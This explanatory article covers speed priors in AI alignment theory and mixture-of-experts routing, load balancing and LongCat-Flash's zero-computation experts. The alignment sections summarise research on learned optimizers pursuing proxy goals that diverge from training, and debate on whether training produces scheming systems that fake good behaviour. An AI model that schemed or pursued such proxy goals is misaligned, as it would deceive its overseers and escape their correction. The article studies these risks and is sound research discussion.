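# Mixture-of-Experts Routing, Activation Sparsity and the Speed Prior in Neural Networks

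## What a speed prior is, and why an ordinary network seems to have none

A speed prior is a bias in learning towards computations that take few steps. In statistics, a prior is the weight each possible explanation carries before any data arrive. Many programs can fit the same data, and the prior determines which of them a learner should prefer. A simplicity prior favours programs with short descriptions, however long they run, while a speed prior also takes running time into account. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber published the first exact version of a speed prior in 2002. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, later used the idea to ask whether pressure for speed would steer a neural network towards narrow rules and away from general-purpose reasoning.

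A speed prior is hard to apply to ordinary neural networks, because they do the same arithmetic on every input. If every computation takes the same amount of work, a preference for less work can't favor one over another. Mixture-of-experts models might be different because they run only some of their parts on each piece of text, and so might networks with sparse activations, which leave many of their internal units at zero. Either kind could, in principle, do more work on one input than on another.

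### What a network computes on one token

A language model processes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Most current models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers, often several dozen. Each token is represented as a list of numbers, and every layer updates that list in two stages. The attention stage mixes in information from earlier tokens. The feed-forward block then processes each token's list separately. It multiplies the list by a matrix to get a longer list of "hidden units", applies a simple function to each unit (a common one replaces negative numbers with zero), and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the original length. The entries of these matrices are parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

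The usual unit of arithmetic is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication. Suppose the list has 1,000 numbers and the block has 4,000 hidden units. Each hidden unit needs 1,000 multiplications and about as many additions, so the first matrix takes 8 million FLOPs, and the second takes the same. The block therefore uses 16 million FLOPs for its 8 million parameters, or two per parameter. Attention at the same width has four 1,000 by 1,000 matrices, which add 8 million FLOPs, and looking back over the text adds about 4,000 FLOPs for each token so far. With *n* tokens of text, one layer takes roughly 24 million + 4,000*n* FLOPs.

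Nothing in that sum depends on what the token is. Its position matters a little, since later tokens have more text to look back on. But the word "the" in a stock phrase costs exactly as much as the last digit of a long multiplication at the same position. Zeros don't help either. If the simple function sets nine hidden units in ten to zero, standard software still multiplies all those zeros by their parameters and adds up the results. A network that uses all its parameters on every token is a dense network. (A dense model can still spend more on a hard problem by writing out more tokens, but each of those tokens again costs the full amount.)

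A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the single feed-forward block with several parallel blocks, called experts. For each token, a small learned function called the router scores the experts, and only those with the best scores run. With eight experts, each as large as the block above, the layer stores 64 million feed-forward parameters. If one expert runs, the active parameters (those the model uses on this token) number about 8 million, and the active compute (the arithmetic it performs) is 16 million FLOPs, plus 16,000 for the router. The layer can therefore store far more parameters than it uses on a token, but the amount of compute need not vary between tokens. If the router always picks exactly one expert, the compute is the same for every token.

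### Schmidhuber's prior and the looser ones

Schmidhuber was answering Ray Solomonoff, who in the 1960s had proposed a universal method of prediction. Solomonoff's method weighs every program by its length. A program *p* of |*p*| bits gets weight $2^{-|p|}$, so that each extra bit halves the weight, and the probability of a string *x* is the sum over all programs that print something starting with *x*:

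$$M(x) = \sum_{p \to x} 2^{-|p|}$$

The sum is the probability that a universal computer prints something beginning with *x* when its program consists of coin flips. It doesn't account for running time, and Schmidhuber (2002) objected in *The Speed Prior* that it therefore gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute. The sum is also incomputable.

Schmidhuber's replacement starts from a postulate, stated in *The New AI* (2003), that the total probability of everything that no method can compute within time *t* is at most inversely proportional to *t*. The reasoning is that if a machine generated the data, it presumably had limited resources.

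He then gave a coin-flipping procedure that yields such a prior. The procedure guesses a program bit by bit and runs it as it goes, under a time allowance. Each guessed bit halves the allowance. When the program exceeds its allowance, another coin flip decides whether the allowance doubles or the run ends. Take a program of *l* bits that needs *T* steps. Guessing its bits correctly has probability $2^{-l}$. Making up for the *l* halvings and then reaching *T* steps takes about $l + \log_2 T$ lucky flips, which has probability $2^{-l}/T$. Multiply the two and the program's weight is about $2^{-2l}/T$. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, prove that Schmidhuber's prior has this form up to a constant factor, and they propose a variant that counts length only once:

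$$S_{Kt}(x) = \sum_{p \to x} \frac{2^{-|p|}}{t(p,x)}$$

Here $t(p,x)$ is the time that *p* takes to compute *x*. Two hypothetical programs that print the same data show how the three formulas differ. Program A is short and slow, and program B is longer and fast.

| | Length | Steps | Weight under Solomonoff | Weight under Filan and colleagues | Weight under Schmidhuber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
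| Program A | 100 bits | $2^{40}$ | $2^{-100}$ | $2^{-140}$ | $2^{-240}$ |
| Program B | 120 bits | $2^{10}$ | $2^{-120}$ | $2^{-130}$ | $2^{-250}$ |

Solomonoff's prior favours the short program by a factor of about a million. The variant favours the fast one by about a thousand, because it penalises one doubling of the running time as much as one extra bit. Schmidhuber's own prior still favours the short program by about a thousand, because it penalises one extra bit as much as two doublings. The original Speed Prior is therefore a strong simplicity prior with an added penalty for running time. Nobody could train a network with either version directly, because Filan and colleagues show that neither is computable in polynomial time. They leave practical uses to future work.

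In AI alignment, the term "speed prior" has a looser meaning. The researcher Evan Hubinger uses it in *Musings on the Speed Prior* for a class of biases. Some penalize a weighted combination of a program's length and the number of steps it takes, which can be the maximum over all inputs or the average over some set of them. Others penalize circuits, which are networks of logic gates without loops, for their size (the number of gates) or depth (the longest chain of gates from input to output).

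These differ more than their shared name suggests. A step that a program takes only on rare inputs adds little to its average time but may determine its maximum. A circuit has no rare steps, because every gate runs on every input. Hubinger notes that the number of gates is a kind of description length, so a prior over circuit size is already partly a simplicity prior. A commenter on the post found it odd to call this a speed prior at all.

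### Why a charge on time would favour heuristics

A heuristic is a narrow learned rule or stored fact that takes little compute to run and works on a limited range of inputs. General-purpose reasoning, such as search or planning, reuses one procedure across many tasks and takes more steps on each. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) asked when training would produce a network that runs its own search, comparing possible outputs or plans against an internal objective. They worried that this objective might not match the one the developers trained for.

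A search procedure can have a shorter description than the solution it finds. Suppose the task is to get through one long, complicated maze. A list of every turn solves it quickly, but the list grows with the maze. A general path-finding procedure has a short description and solves all other mazes as well. A training process with a strong enough preference for short descriptions might therefore arrive at the general procedure after seeing a single maze.

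Variety in the task pushes the same way, and Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model of how. Training has a total of *P* bits of selection to apply, where one bit cuts the set of candidate policies in half. The environment contains *N* kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy. Training can spend its bits on tuned responses, which it has to spread over all *N* situations. Or it can spend $f(x)$ bits on building a search procedure that then brings *x* bits to bear on whatever situation turns up. Each situation receives

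$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

and training picks the *x* that makes this largest. To see it work, let *P* be 1,000 and let $f(x)$ be $10x$. The expression becomes $1000/N + x(1 - 10/N)$. With fewer than ten situations, every bit of search costs more than it brings, and the best policy is all tuned responses. With more than ten, the best policy has as much search as training can afford.

This formula leaves out running time, and the 2019 paper discusses a time penalty only in words, but one is easy to add. If each bit of search at run time incurs a penalty *c*, the bracket becomes $1 - c - 10/N$. With *c* at one half, the threshold above which search is favored rises from 10 situations to 20. A moderate penalty therefore delays the switch to search, and only a penalty of a full bit per bit prevents it. This fits the paper's hypothesis that a time penalty would lead training to work out useful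 heuristics in advance, leaving the network less to do at run time. The paper also offers a conjecture, labeled speculative, that the smallest or shallowest circuit that solves a problem never performs a search.

The same paper argues that a time penalty makes learned search less likely, but also less trustworthy when it does appear. Pressure to be fast favors working things out in advance, and this applies to goals as well as answers. The paper illustrates this with human evolution. People care directly about food, company and pain. Deducing these concerns from the aim of spreading their genes would be ruinously slow, since a child would have to infer that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chances of having children twenty years later. Similarly, a network that does search, under pressure to be fast, may end up pursuing a convenient proxy for its training objective, and the proxy may diverge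 from the objective in new conditions. The paper gives no way to tell which of the two effects is larger.

Hubinger's *Musings on the Speed Prior* raises a further difficulty. The fastest way to search for a good algorithm is to try the ones that are easiest to find, which are probably simple, rather than to look for the fastest one. So if a network under a speed prior does its own search over algorithms, the ones it finds may reflect a simplicity prior.

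His example of colliding spheres shows most clearly how a speed prior harms generalisation. Perfect spheres bounce around inside a fixed cube, and a program has to predict their motion. In the training data, most spheres touch only their near neighbours. A simplicity prior favours checking every pair for a collision, because specifying which pairs to skip would make the program longer. A speed prior favours skipping them. With 1,000 spheres there are 499,500 pairs. If each sphere has ten neighbours, a program that checks only those neighbours makes 5,000 checks, about a hundredth of the work, and predicts the training data just as well. Once the spheres mix, two that started at opposite ends of the cube can meet. The fast program never checks that pair, so it predicts that they pass through each other.

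A program can be both fast and general in this example, though. Programmers who simulate particles often sort them into a grid and recompute at intervals which ones are close. This is far faster than checking all pairs, and it still works after the particles mix. A pure speed prior would favor a program that skips even the recomputing, if the training data never made it necessary. Hubinger's own reply in defense of the speed prior is similar. He argues that the program has to learn mixing if the data includes enough of it. He adds that a program trained under a penalty on circuit size should at least handle collisions at new positions inside a familiar region.

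A heavy enough penalty on time yields a lookup table, which stores an answer for every training input and has none for any other. A milder form of this failure occurs with loops. A program can save time by writing out the five repetitions that the training data called for, but it then fails on the first input that needs six. Commenters on the post pointed out that this depends on how one measures time. Finding an entry in a large table takes a circuit whose depth grows with the logarithm of the table's size, while a function that reads off the last bit of its input has constant depth, so memorising is not always the fastest option.

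The human brain is also evidence that favouring speed doesn't necessarily produce shallow rules. It has a great deal of memory and runs slowly in series, so whatever prior its architecture imposes is, as Hubinger says, heavily weighted towards speed, yet it can plan and reason. Nobody has measured how much of that ability survives because of the speed pressure and how much survives in spite of it.

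### Training inside a circuit of fixed size

All these arguments assume that training chooses between computations of different lengths. Belrose and Pope (2024) attacked that assumption directly in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They criticised a common argument about scheming, in which an AI system fakes good behaviour in pursuit of its own goals. According to this argument, training will probably produce a schemer because many more goals lead to scheming than to honest good behaviour. Belrose and Pope answered that, by the same kind of counting, networks should memorise their training data and fail on everything else, which is mostly false. They also rejected Solomonoff's theory as a guide to neural networks.

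Hubinger disputed the mathematics in the comments. One of the two replied that deep learning adjusts the parameters of a single arithmetic circuit, whose structure, size and running time the designers fix before training. Because it does not search over programs or circuits of varying length, he argued, Solomonoff's prior, speed priors and circuit priors are all irrelevant. Hubinger answered that it is trivially easy to restrict the formalism to algorithms of a fixed size, and that he usually does so. His opponent saw no way to do this and asked for an example.

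As a crude example, suppose the parameters of a network amount to *B* bits, and some algorithm needs *b* of those bits set in a particular way, leaving the others free. Then $2^{B-b}$ of the $2^B$ possible settings implement the algorithm, a share of $2^{-b}$. This is the same as Solomonoff's weight, even though the network's size is fixed. The example makes the large assumption that the chance of training finding an algorithm is proportional to the number of settings that implement it, whereas real training starts from one point and follows the slope of the error. Still, Hubinger's reply holds up as a defence of a simplicity prior. *Deep learning as program synthesis*, a post from January 2026, similarly argues that deep learning works because it searches for simple algorithms that explain the data.

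The reply is much weaker as a defence of a speed prior. Every one of the $2^B$ settings performs the same number of operations, *T*. The speed prior of Filan and colleagues divides each program's weight by its running time, so here it divides every weight by *T* and leaves their relative weights unchanged. Only the simplicity prior remains. Speed can still matter when developers choose between a larger and a smaller network, but that choice happens outside the training run.

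An ordinary network does limit computation time in one way. A single pass has a fixed number of layers, so it can't fit a computation that needs more sequential steps than there are layers. Hubinger and colleagues call this an implicit penalty on time. They expect memory to loosen it, because a system that can store intermediate results has longer to finish. The limit excludes computations that are too long, but it doesn't favor shorter ones among those that fit.

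The other qualification comes from the critics. Belrose and Pope argue that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, in which long chains of if-then reasoning would be hard to implement. If they are right, training has a bias towards few sequential steps, even though this saves no arithmetic because the layers that contribute little still run. The fixed running time therefore rules out a reward for doing less arithmetic, but not every bias that resembles one for speed.

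What a dense network has is a compute budget, a fixed amount of compute that it must spend whether or not the token needs it. A compute price is something else: a cost in the training objective that rises with the compute used. In symbols, training with a price minimises

$$\text{prediction error} + \lambda C$$

where *C* is the active compute and λ sets how much each FLOP costs. In a dense network *C* is the same for every setting of the parameters. The second term is then a constant, and no adjustment of the parameters can reduce it, however large λ is.

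A fixed parameter budget constrains a network differently from a penalty on each use of a computation. Parameters that serve one computation can't fully serve another, so computations compete for them. When the network has spare capacity, the pressure from this competition may be close to nothing, but a per-use penalty still applies.

In mixture-of-experts models and sparse networks, *C* might not be constant. Whether it varies with the input depends on the system, since a model may run a fixed amount of compute and vary only which parts are active. If the amount does vary, it also matters whether training penalizes using more and what kind of computation that penalty discourages. Calling a computation a "heuristic" doesn't settle that last question, because retrieving a stored fact also takes arithmetic, and a penalty on FLOPs might discourage rarely needed knowledge as much as long reasoning.

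## Fixed top-k routing, from the Switch Transformer to DeepSeek-V3

In the usual mixture-of-experts model, each layer holds *N* experts and runs the *k* with the highest router scores for each token. Developers fix *k* before training, so the token determines which experts run but not how many. Training also has to keep the experts about equally busy. The methods for doing this discourage uneven load, not compute, though they can look like a compute penalty.

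### One layer, step by step

Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, set out the standard calculation. The token reaches the layer as a list of numbers *x*. The router is a single matrix *W* with one row per expert, so multiplying *x* by it gives one score per expert, $h = Wx$. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{h_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{h_j}}$$

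The *k* experts with the largest $p_i$ run, each as an ordinary feed-forward block $E_i$. The layer adds up their outputs, weighting each by its $p_i$:

$$y = \sum_{i \in \mathcal{T}} p_i \, E_i(x)$$

where $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of *k* winners. Take four experts with scores 2, 1, 0 and −1. Softmax gives 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. With *k* = 2, the output is 0.64 times the first expert's result plus 0.24 times the second's, and the other two experts do no arithmetic on this token.

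Training adjusts the router and the experts together using gradients, which measure how much a small change to each parameter would raise or lower the error. Picking the top *k* is all-or-nothing and has no usable gradient, so the router learns only through the weights $p_i$. In the earlier *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017) discarded all but the top *k* scores before applying softmax. When *k* is 1, the chosen expert's weight is always exactly 1, and the router gets no gradient from it. They therefore thought *k* had to be greater than 1. Fedus and colleagues applied softmax to the scores of all *N* experts, so the weight can change even when only one expert is chosen. They ran one expert per token and found that this reduced the computation needed for routing without hurting quality.

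DeepSeek-V3, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, follows this plan with some changes. It has 61 layers (DeepSeek, 2024). The first three have ordinary feed-forward blocks, and each of the other 58 has 256 routed experts plus one that runs on every token. The router passes each expert's score through a sigmoid, which maps it to between 0 and 1 independently of the other scores. It then keeps the eight highest-scoring experts and rescales their weights to add up to 1. The model stores 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion on each token. Every token goes through 58 × 8 = 464 routed experts, no matter how easy or hard it is to predict.

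Open models released in 2026 activate an even smaller fraction of their parameters. According to The Decoder's *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital*, Trinity-Large-Thinking, from the American start-up Arcee AI, has about 400 billion parameters and uses about 13 billion per token, running four of 256 experts. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (Li, 2026), a survey completed with the help of an AI coding tool, lists the same kinds of figures for other models.

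| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Experts run per layer | Active share of parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8×7B (2024) | 46.7 billion | 12.9 billion | 2 of 8 | 28% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 8 of 256 | 5.5% |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 1,040 billion | 32.6 billion | 8 of 384 | 3.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b (2025) | 116.8 billion | 5.1 billion | 4 of 128 | 4.4% |
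| Trinity-Large-Thinking (2026) | about 400 billion | about 13 billion | 4 of 256 | 3.3% |

Kimi K2 has 22 times as many parameters as Mixtral but uses only two and a half times as many to process each token. Total parameter counts are still rising. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, said Kimi K3 had 2.8 trillion parameters when it launched the model in July 2026, according to NDTV's *China Launches World's Largest Open AI Model To Rival US Tech Giants*.

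### Why routers collapse onto a few experts

Without intervention, a router tends to send most tokens to the same few experts. Shazeer and colleagues observed this and explained it as a feedback loop. Only the experts that run on a token receive a gradient from it, so an expert that happens to receive slightly more tokens early on improves faster. Its scores then rise, and the router sends it even more tokens.

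They trained a language model with 256 experts, four of which ran on each word, and did nothing to balance the load among them. The busiest expert received 17.8 times the average load. The average expert processed 1.6% of the words, so the busiest one processed about 28%. The model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error where lower is better, was 39.8, compared with about 35.6 for the same model with balancing.

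Collapse also wastes hardware. In a large model the experts sit on different chips, and the layer can't finish until the chip with the busiest expert has finished. Balancing the traffic would therefore be useful even if it didn't improve the model's predictions.

### Losses that charge for popularity

Shazeer and colleagues added two terms to the training objective. The *importance* term sums the weights each expert receives over a batch and penalises variation between experts. Experts with equal importance can still do unequal work, because one might get a few examples with large weights and another many with small ones. The *load* term therefore penalises variation in the number of examples each expert receives. That number changes in whole steps and has no gradient, so they replaced it with a smooth estimate. The router adds random noise to its scores, and the estimate sums, over the batch,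 the probability that an expert would make the top *k* if the noise on its score were drawn again.

Either term was enough on its own. The busiest expert had 1.47 times the average load with only the importance term, and 1.15 times with only the load term. Perplexity was between 35.6 and 35.7 in every run that used at least one of the terms, even though their strengths varied by a factor of 100. In that experiment, stronger balancing did not worsen the predictions.

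The Switch Transformer of Fedus and colleagues merged the two terms into one:

$$\text{loss} = \alpha \, N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i \, P_i$$

Here $f_i$ is the fraction of the batch's tokens that go to expert *i*, $P_i$ is the average probability that the router gives expert *i* across the batch, and α, set to 0.01, controls the strength of the loss. The factor *N* keeps the loss comparable between layers with few and many experts. Only $P_i$ has a gradient, since $f_i$ comes from counting tokens.

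Suppose four experts receive 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% of the tokens, with average probabilities 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. Multiplying each expert's token share by its average probability and summing gives 0.34, so the loss is 0.01 × 4 × 0.34 = 0.0136, against 0.01 under perfect balance. The gradient of the loss with respect to average probability is 0.01 × 4 × 0.7 = 0.028 for the busy expert and 0.004 for each of the others. Training therefore shifts probability away from the busy expert until the traffic evens out.

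*A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) questions whether the factor $f_i$ is useful. It argues that $f_i$ would be redundant if even probabilities always produced even traffic, and that the loss could fail to balance traffic if they didn't. The second concern is reasonable, because two experts with nearly identical probabilities can receive very different traffic if one of them wins every close contest. But $f_i$ isn't redundant in this formula. Without it, the sum would be the sum of the probabilities, which is always 1, so the loss would have no gradient.

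### Capacity limits and dropped tokens

The loss only encourages balance, but Fedus and colleagues used chips that required the number of tokens per expert to be fixed in advance. They therefore gave every expert a capacity equal to an even share of the batch multiplied by a safety margin. With 1,024 tokens, 64 experts, one expert per token and a margin of 1.25, each expert has room for 20 tokens. If a 21st arrives, the layer skips it, and the token's vector passes unchanged to the next layer through the residual connection, which carries each layer's input forward.

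The Switch Transformer typically dropped fewer than 1% of tokens. Raising the capacity factor, which sets how many tokens each expert has room for, reduces dropping, but unused slots still take up computation and memory. In tests with 128 experts, cutting the factor from 2.0 to 1.0 raised training speed from 860 to 1,000 examples per second and made predictions very slightly worse.

In the early systems, active compute varied between tokens only when a token was dropped and so received less than its neighbours. A token was dropped because its expert was full, regardless of how much compute the token needed, and nothing in training rewarded the saving. DeepSeek-V3 doesn't have this variation, because it spreads tokens across experts evenly enough to drop none in training or inference.

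### Balancing without a loss

By 2024, researchers at DeepSeek saw the balancing loss itself as a problem. In *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried setting its weight α to 0.01, 0.001, 0.0001 and zero. Small values let the router collapse, and large ones made the model noticeably worse at predicting text. Fedus and colleagues had found 0.01 harmless, so the damage evidently depends on the model. Wang and colleagues suggest that the balancing gradient pulls the parameters in directions unrelated to language.

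Their remedy adds a bias $b_i$ to each expert's score, and the router picks the top *k* by $s_i + b_i$. After each batch, they count the tokens that went to each expert, then lower its bias by a fixed step if it received more than the average or raise it by the same step if it received less. The bias affects only which experts run. The weight on an expert's output still comes from the original score $s_i$, and no gradient passes through the bias.

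For example, suppose the router scores expert A at 0.60 and expert B at 0.58 for a token, and one place is left. A has been overloaded and B underloaded for 15 steps, with a step size of 0.001. Their adjusted scores are now 0.585 and 0.595, so B runs, with a weight based on its original score of 0.58. The method avoids disturbing the gradient, but it balances the load by running a lower-scoring expert when the scores are close.

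The biases have to come from past batches. If the layer balanced each batch using that batch's own counts, later words in a sentence could influence which experts ran on earlier ones, leaking information about the words the model is supposed to predict. Wang and colleagues raise this problem with Expert Choice, in which each expert picks its own tokens so that the load is perfectly even. They calculate that a nine-layer model with 16 experts could leak about 50 bits per token this way, more than enough to identify the next word.

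In a one-billion-parameter model, the bias method lowered perplexity from 9.56 to 9.50. The busiest expert's load fell from 72% above its fair share to 4% above. The gains were similar in a three-billion-parameter model.

DeepSeek used this method in DeepSeek-V3, with a step of 0.001 for most of training and no adjustment over the last 500 billion tokens. It also kept a very weak balancing loss, with a strength of 0.0001, to prevent extreme imbalance within any single stretch of text. As Li points out, it is therefore inaccurate to call the model free of a balancing loss.

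Wang and colleagues also tested steps proportional to the imbalance, but these balanced the load only slightly better and did not improve predictions, so they kept the simpler fixed step. The fixed step later caused trouble in Arcee AI's early runs for Trinity Large, which has 256 experts. Traffic oscillated, some experts fell out of use, and the model stopped improving. The Decoder reports that the company switched to proportional, smoothed corrections and made five other changes at the same time, so it is unclear how much the new rule contributed. *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026) describes a model of brain scans that also failed to stay balanced with the fixed step. That project switched to proportional steps too, and capped the size of the biases.

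### Why a fixed k is a budget and not a price

A compute price, the term λ*C* in the training objective, can only work if the active compute *C* varies. Take a layer with 64 experts and *k* = 4, where each expert has 1,000 inputs and costs 16 million FLOPs. The four experts cost 64 million FLOPs, and the router's scoring adds 128,000. This is the cost for every token and for every setting of the parameters, so

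$$C = 64{,}128{,}000 \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{\partial C}{\partial \theta} = 0$$

where θ stands for any parameter in the layer. As in a dense network, λ*C* is then a constant, so no gradient can reward using less. If one expert would have done for a given token, the other three run anyway. The router can give them small weights, and they can produce outputs near zero, but the arithmetic still happens.

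An earlier design by Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues included a loss that controlled how much of the network ran on each example. Shazeer and colleagues explained in a 2017 footnote that they left this loss out because their fixed *k* already enforced that amount. They thus replaced something close to a penalty on computation with a fixed limit. Fedus and colleagues kept computation per token constant to find out what adding parameters would do by itself.

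The balancing loss penalizes an expert's popularity, not the compute a token uses. It is easy to mistake for a compute penalty because it varies and has a gradient. In the Switch Transformer's formula, the penalty for putting probability on expert *i* is proportional to $f_i$, the share of all tokens that go there. If the word "the" and the last digit of a long multiplication go to the same expert, they therefore receive the same penalty. Moving the digit to a less popular expert lowers the balancing loss but leaves the FLOPs unchanged. The shares always add up to the same total, so a layer can reduce this loss by spreading its tokens more evenly but not by processing fewer of them. DeepSeek-V3's biases are even less like a compute penalty, because they don't enter the training objective.

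A budget does constrain what the model can learn. A computation that needs more than four experts in one layer won't fit, much as a computation with too many sequential steps won't fit in a network with too few layers. Experts also compete for the four places, so running one means leaving out the fifth-best. But among computations that fit the budget, those that need less compute have no advantage. Only the developers can save compute, by choosing a smaller *k* before training starts. The exception is a model in which some experts do no arithmetic, such as LongCat-Flash, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Meituan. Its router still fills a fixed number of places, but an empty expert uses no compute.

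### A rare skill in a balanced layer

Even with compute fixed, balancing could affect what the experts learn. In most current models, it prevents a layer from giving rare skills their own experts, which would sit idle until a token needed them.

In the earlier layer with 64 experts and *k* = 4, an even load sends each expert 4/64 = 6.25% of all tokens, or 62,500 per million. Suppose that some skill, such as converting between two old calendars, is needed on 0.1% of tokens, or 1,000 per million. If all of those tokens go to the same expert, they make up 1.6% of the tokens it processes. The other 98.4% must be tokens that don't need that skill.

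Even if training began with an expert that handled only this skill, balancing would soon send it other tokens, and the calendar rules would have to share its parameters. The expert's load would be 1.6% of the average. The balancing loss would penalize probability placed on it at only 1.6% of the usual rate, so the gradient would push other tokens towards it. Under the bias method, its bias would rise at every step, and after a few hundred steps it would add several tenths to a score that runs from 0 to 1.

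An expert could serve only a skill needed on 0.1% of words if its fair share of traffic were 0.1% or less, which takes at least 4,000 experts at *k* = 4. Current models have far fewer, and the skill would fill only 3.2% of one expert's traffic in DeepSeek-V3 and 6.4% in Trinity Large. In 2017, Shazeer and colleagues used 65,536 experts in one layer, with four running per word, so the skill would fill about 16 experts. Their model's perplexity was 39% lower than that of a model with the same compute and no experts, but it rose when they doubled the number of experts to 131,072.

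Balancing discourages the router from keeping a common skill in one expert. If a quarter of all tokens need some general procedure, one expert holding it would get four times its fair share of traffic. Balancing would push the router to spread those tokens over at least four experts, and each would need its own copy of the procedure or some part of it. So the penalty for popularity falls hardest on computations that many different tokens reuse, and general-purpose reasoning is probably such a computation. The model could still learn the procedure, because it can also be stored in attention, in the ordinary layers, or in the expert that DeepSeek-V3 runs on every token. This argument rests on arithmetic, not measurement, but it suggests that if balancing favours anything, it favours equal use of the experts, which doesn't necessarily mean less computation or narrower skills.

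A skill also doesn't have to correspond to a single expert. There are 635,376 ways to choose four experts out of 64, so a rare skill can have its own combination even if every expert in it is also used for other things. Li suggests that a group of experts that tend to run together may be a better unit for studying specialisation than a single expert, since real routing depends on a mix of word forms, grammar, position and language that labels like "the maths expert" don't capture.

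### What balance costs in specialisation

Surveys tend to describe the trade-off between load balance and specialisation as settled fact. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models*, warn that enforcing balance may make experts less specialised or the routing less accurate, and treat how strongly to balance as an open question. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) attributes the harm to cases where the balancing gradient conflicts with specialisation, and adds that without balancing, rarely used experts get too little gradient to learn from. Li writes that useful specialisation may be uneven, while the hardware needs to avoid overloaded chips. On this view, an even load isn't evidence that the experts have learned anything distinct.

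DeepSeek has the most direct evidence. It compared two models of 16 billion parameters on different kinds of text and found clearer specialisation in the one that used biases. The older loss balanced the load within each sequence, so a long piece of computer code had to spread its tokens over all the experts, including any that had begun to specialise in news or poetry. The bias method balances it over a whole batch, which mixes many texts, so the code can use some experts heavily as long as other texts use the rest.

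In a further test on one-billion-parameter models, the loss that balanced each sequence gave an error of 2.258, and the bias method gave 2.253. A loss that balanced the whole batch also gave 2.253, even though it still added a gradient. With three billion parameters, the error was 2.085 for the per-sequence loss and 2.080 for the other two methods. This weakens Wang and colleagues' explanation of their own method, because the batch-wide loss should have done worse than the biases if the interfering gradient were the main problem. Most of the benefit seems to have come from letting individual sequences be unbalanced.

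The benefit is also small, about half a percent in perplexity. In a larger model, with 228.7 billion parameters, DeepSeek found that replacing the loss with biases raised most benchmark scores. The score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, rose from 37.2% to 39.6%, but the score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell from 68.3% to 67.2%. These results are too little evidence to conclude that looser balance helps reasoning more than knowledge.

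Developers can also balance the load when the model is in use instead of during training. DeepSeek-V3's servers keep extra copies of the busiest experts on other chips, so an uneven load no longer overloads a single chip. In principle, this would let routers specialise as unevenly as suits the data. Li considers it unresolved how far this can go, because the copies take up memory and moving experts between chips adds overhead.

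## LongCat-Flash: experts that do no arithmetic

Active compute in LongCat-Flash varies between tokens because some of the experts its router can select do no arithmetic. Meituan holds the average number of working experts per token at a set level. Using more of them on one token therefore leaves fewer for others, but the model isn't rewarded for using less compute overall.

### Twelve places, eight working experts

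The model has 560 billion parameters in 28 layers, according to Meituan's *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025). Each layer holds 512 ordinary experts and 256 zero-computation experts, which return the token's list of numbers unchanged. The router scores all 768 and picks 12. One token might get nine ordinary experts and three empty ones, while the next gets three ordinary and nine empty. The layer's output is

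$$y = \sum_{i \in \mathcal{T}} p_i \, E_i(x), \qquad E_i(x) = \begin{cases} \text{FFN}_i(x) & \text{if } i \text{ is an ordinary expert} \\ x & \text{if } i \text{ is a zero-computation expert} \end{cases}$$

where FFN stands for a feed-forward block and $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of 12 experts with the highest $p_i + b_i$. As in DeepSeek's load balancing, the bias $b_i$ affects which experts run but not the weight $p_i$ on their outputs.

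Meituan puts the active parameters at between 18.6 and 31.3 billion per token, with an average of about 27 billion. Each ordinary expert has 6,144 inputs and 2,048 hidden units. If it uses three matrices of that size, as many current feed-forward blocks do, it holds 37.7 million parameters, and 12 of them in each of 28 layers hold 12.7 billion, which matches the gap between 18.6 and 31.3 billion. The two limits therefore describe a token routed to no ordinary experts and a token routed to 12 in every layer. The average of 27 billion corresponds to eight per layer. The router controls less than a third of the compute on a typical token, because attention and the other parts that always run account for the rest.

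By the end of the tracked training, the number of working experts in a layer had a standard deviation of about 3. A token's total compute would have a standard deviation of about 0.6 billion active parameters if each layer's count varied independently, because most of the differences would cancel, and about 3.2 billion if all the layers used extra experts on the same tokens.

Meituan chose this design because some tokens are much easier to predict than others. As evidence, it cites speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens and a large one checks them. The small model predicts most of the easy tokens correctly, which suggests that a large model doesn't need its full compute for them.

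### Where the idea came from

Two papers from 2024 introduced the main parts of the design. In *AdaMoE*, Zeng, Miao and colleagues (2024) started from Mixtral, which runs two of its eight experts on every token. They added eight "null" experts that output zero, raised *k* from two to three, and fine-tuned the model on 1,000 examples from each of six question sets. Tokens then used an average of 1.66 ordinary experts instead of two, which cut FLOPs by 15%. Average accuracy was 85.4%, compared with 84.6% for Mixtral fine-tuned without null experts.

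A balancing loss was supposed to set the average number of ordinary experts used per token. If the load were even across eight ordinary and *m* null experts, that average would be $8k/(8+m)$. Zeng and colleagues tried nine combinations of *k* and *m* on a test of commonsense reasoning, and in eight of them the model used more ordinary experts than this formula gives. With 40 null experts and *k* = 8, it used 1.64 instead of 1.33. When they reduced use to 0.77 ordinary experts per token, accuracy was 66.3%, compared with 76.4% for ordinary fine-tuning.

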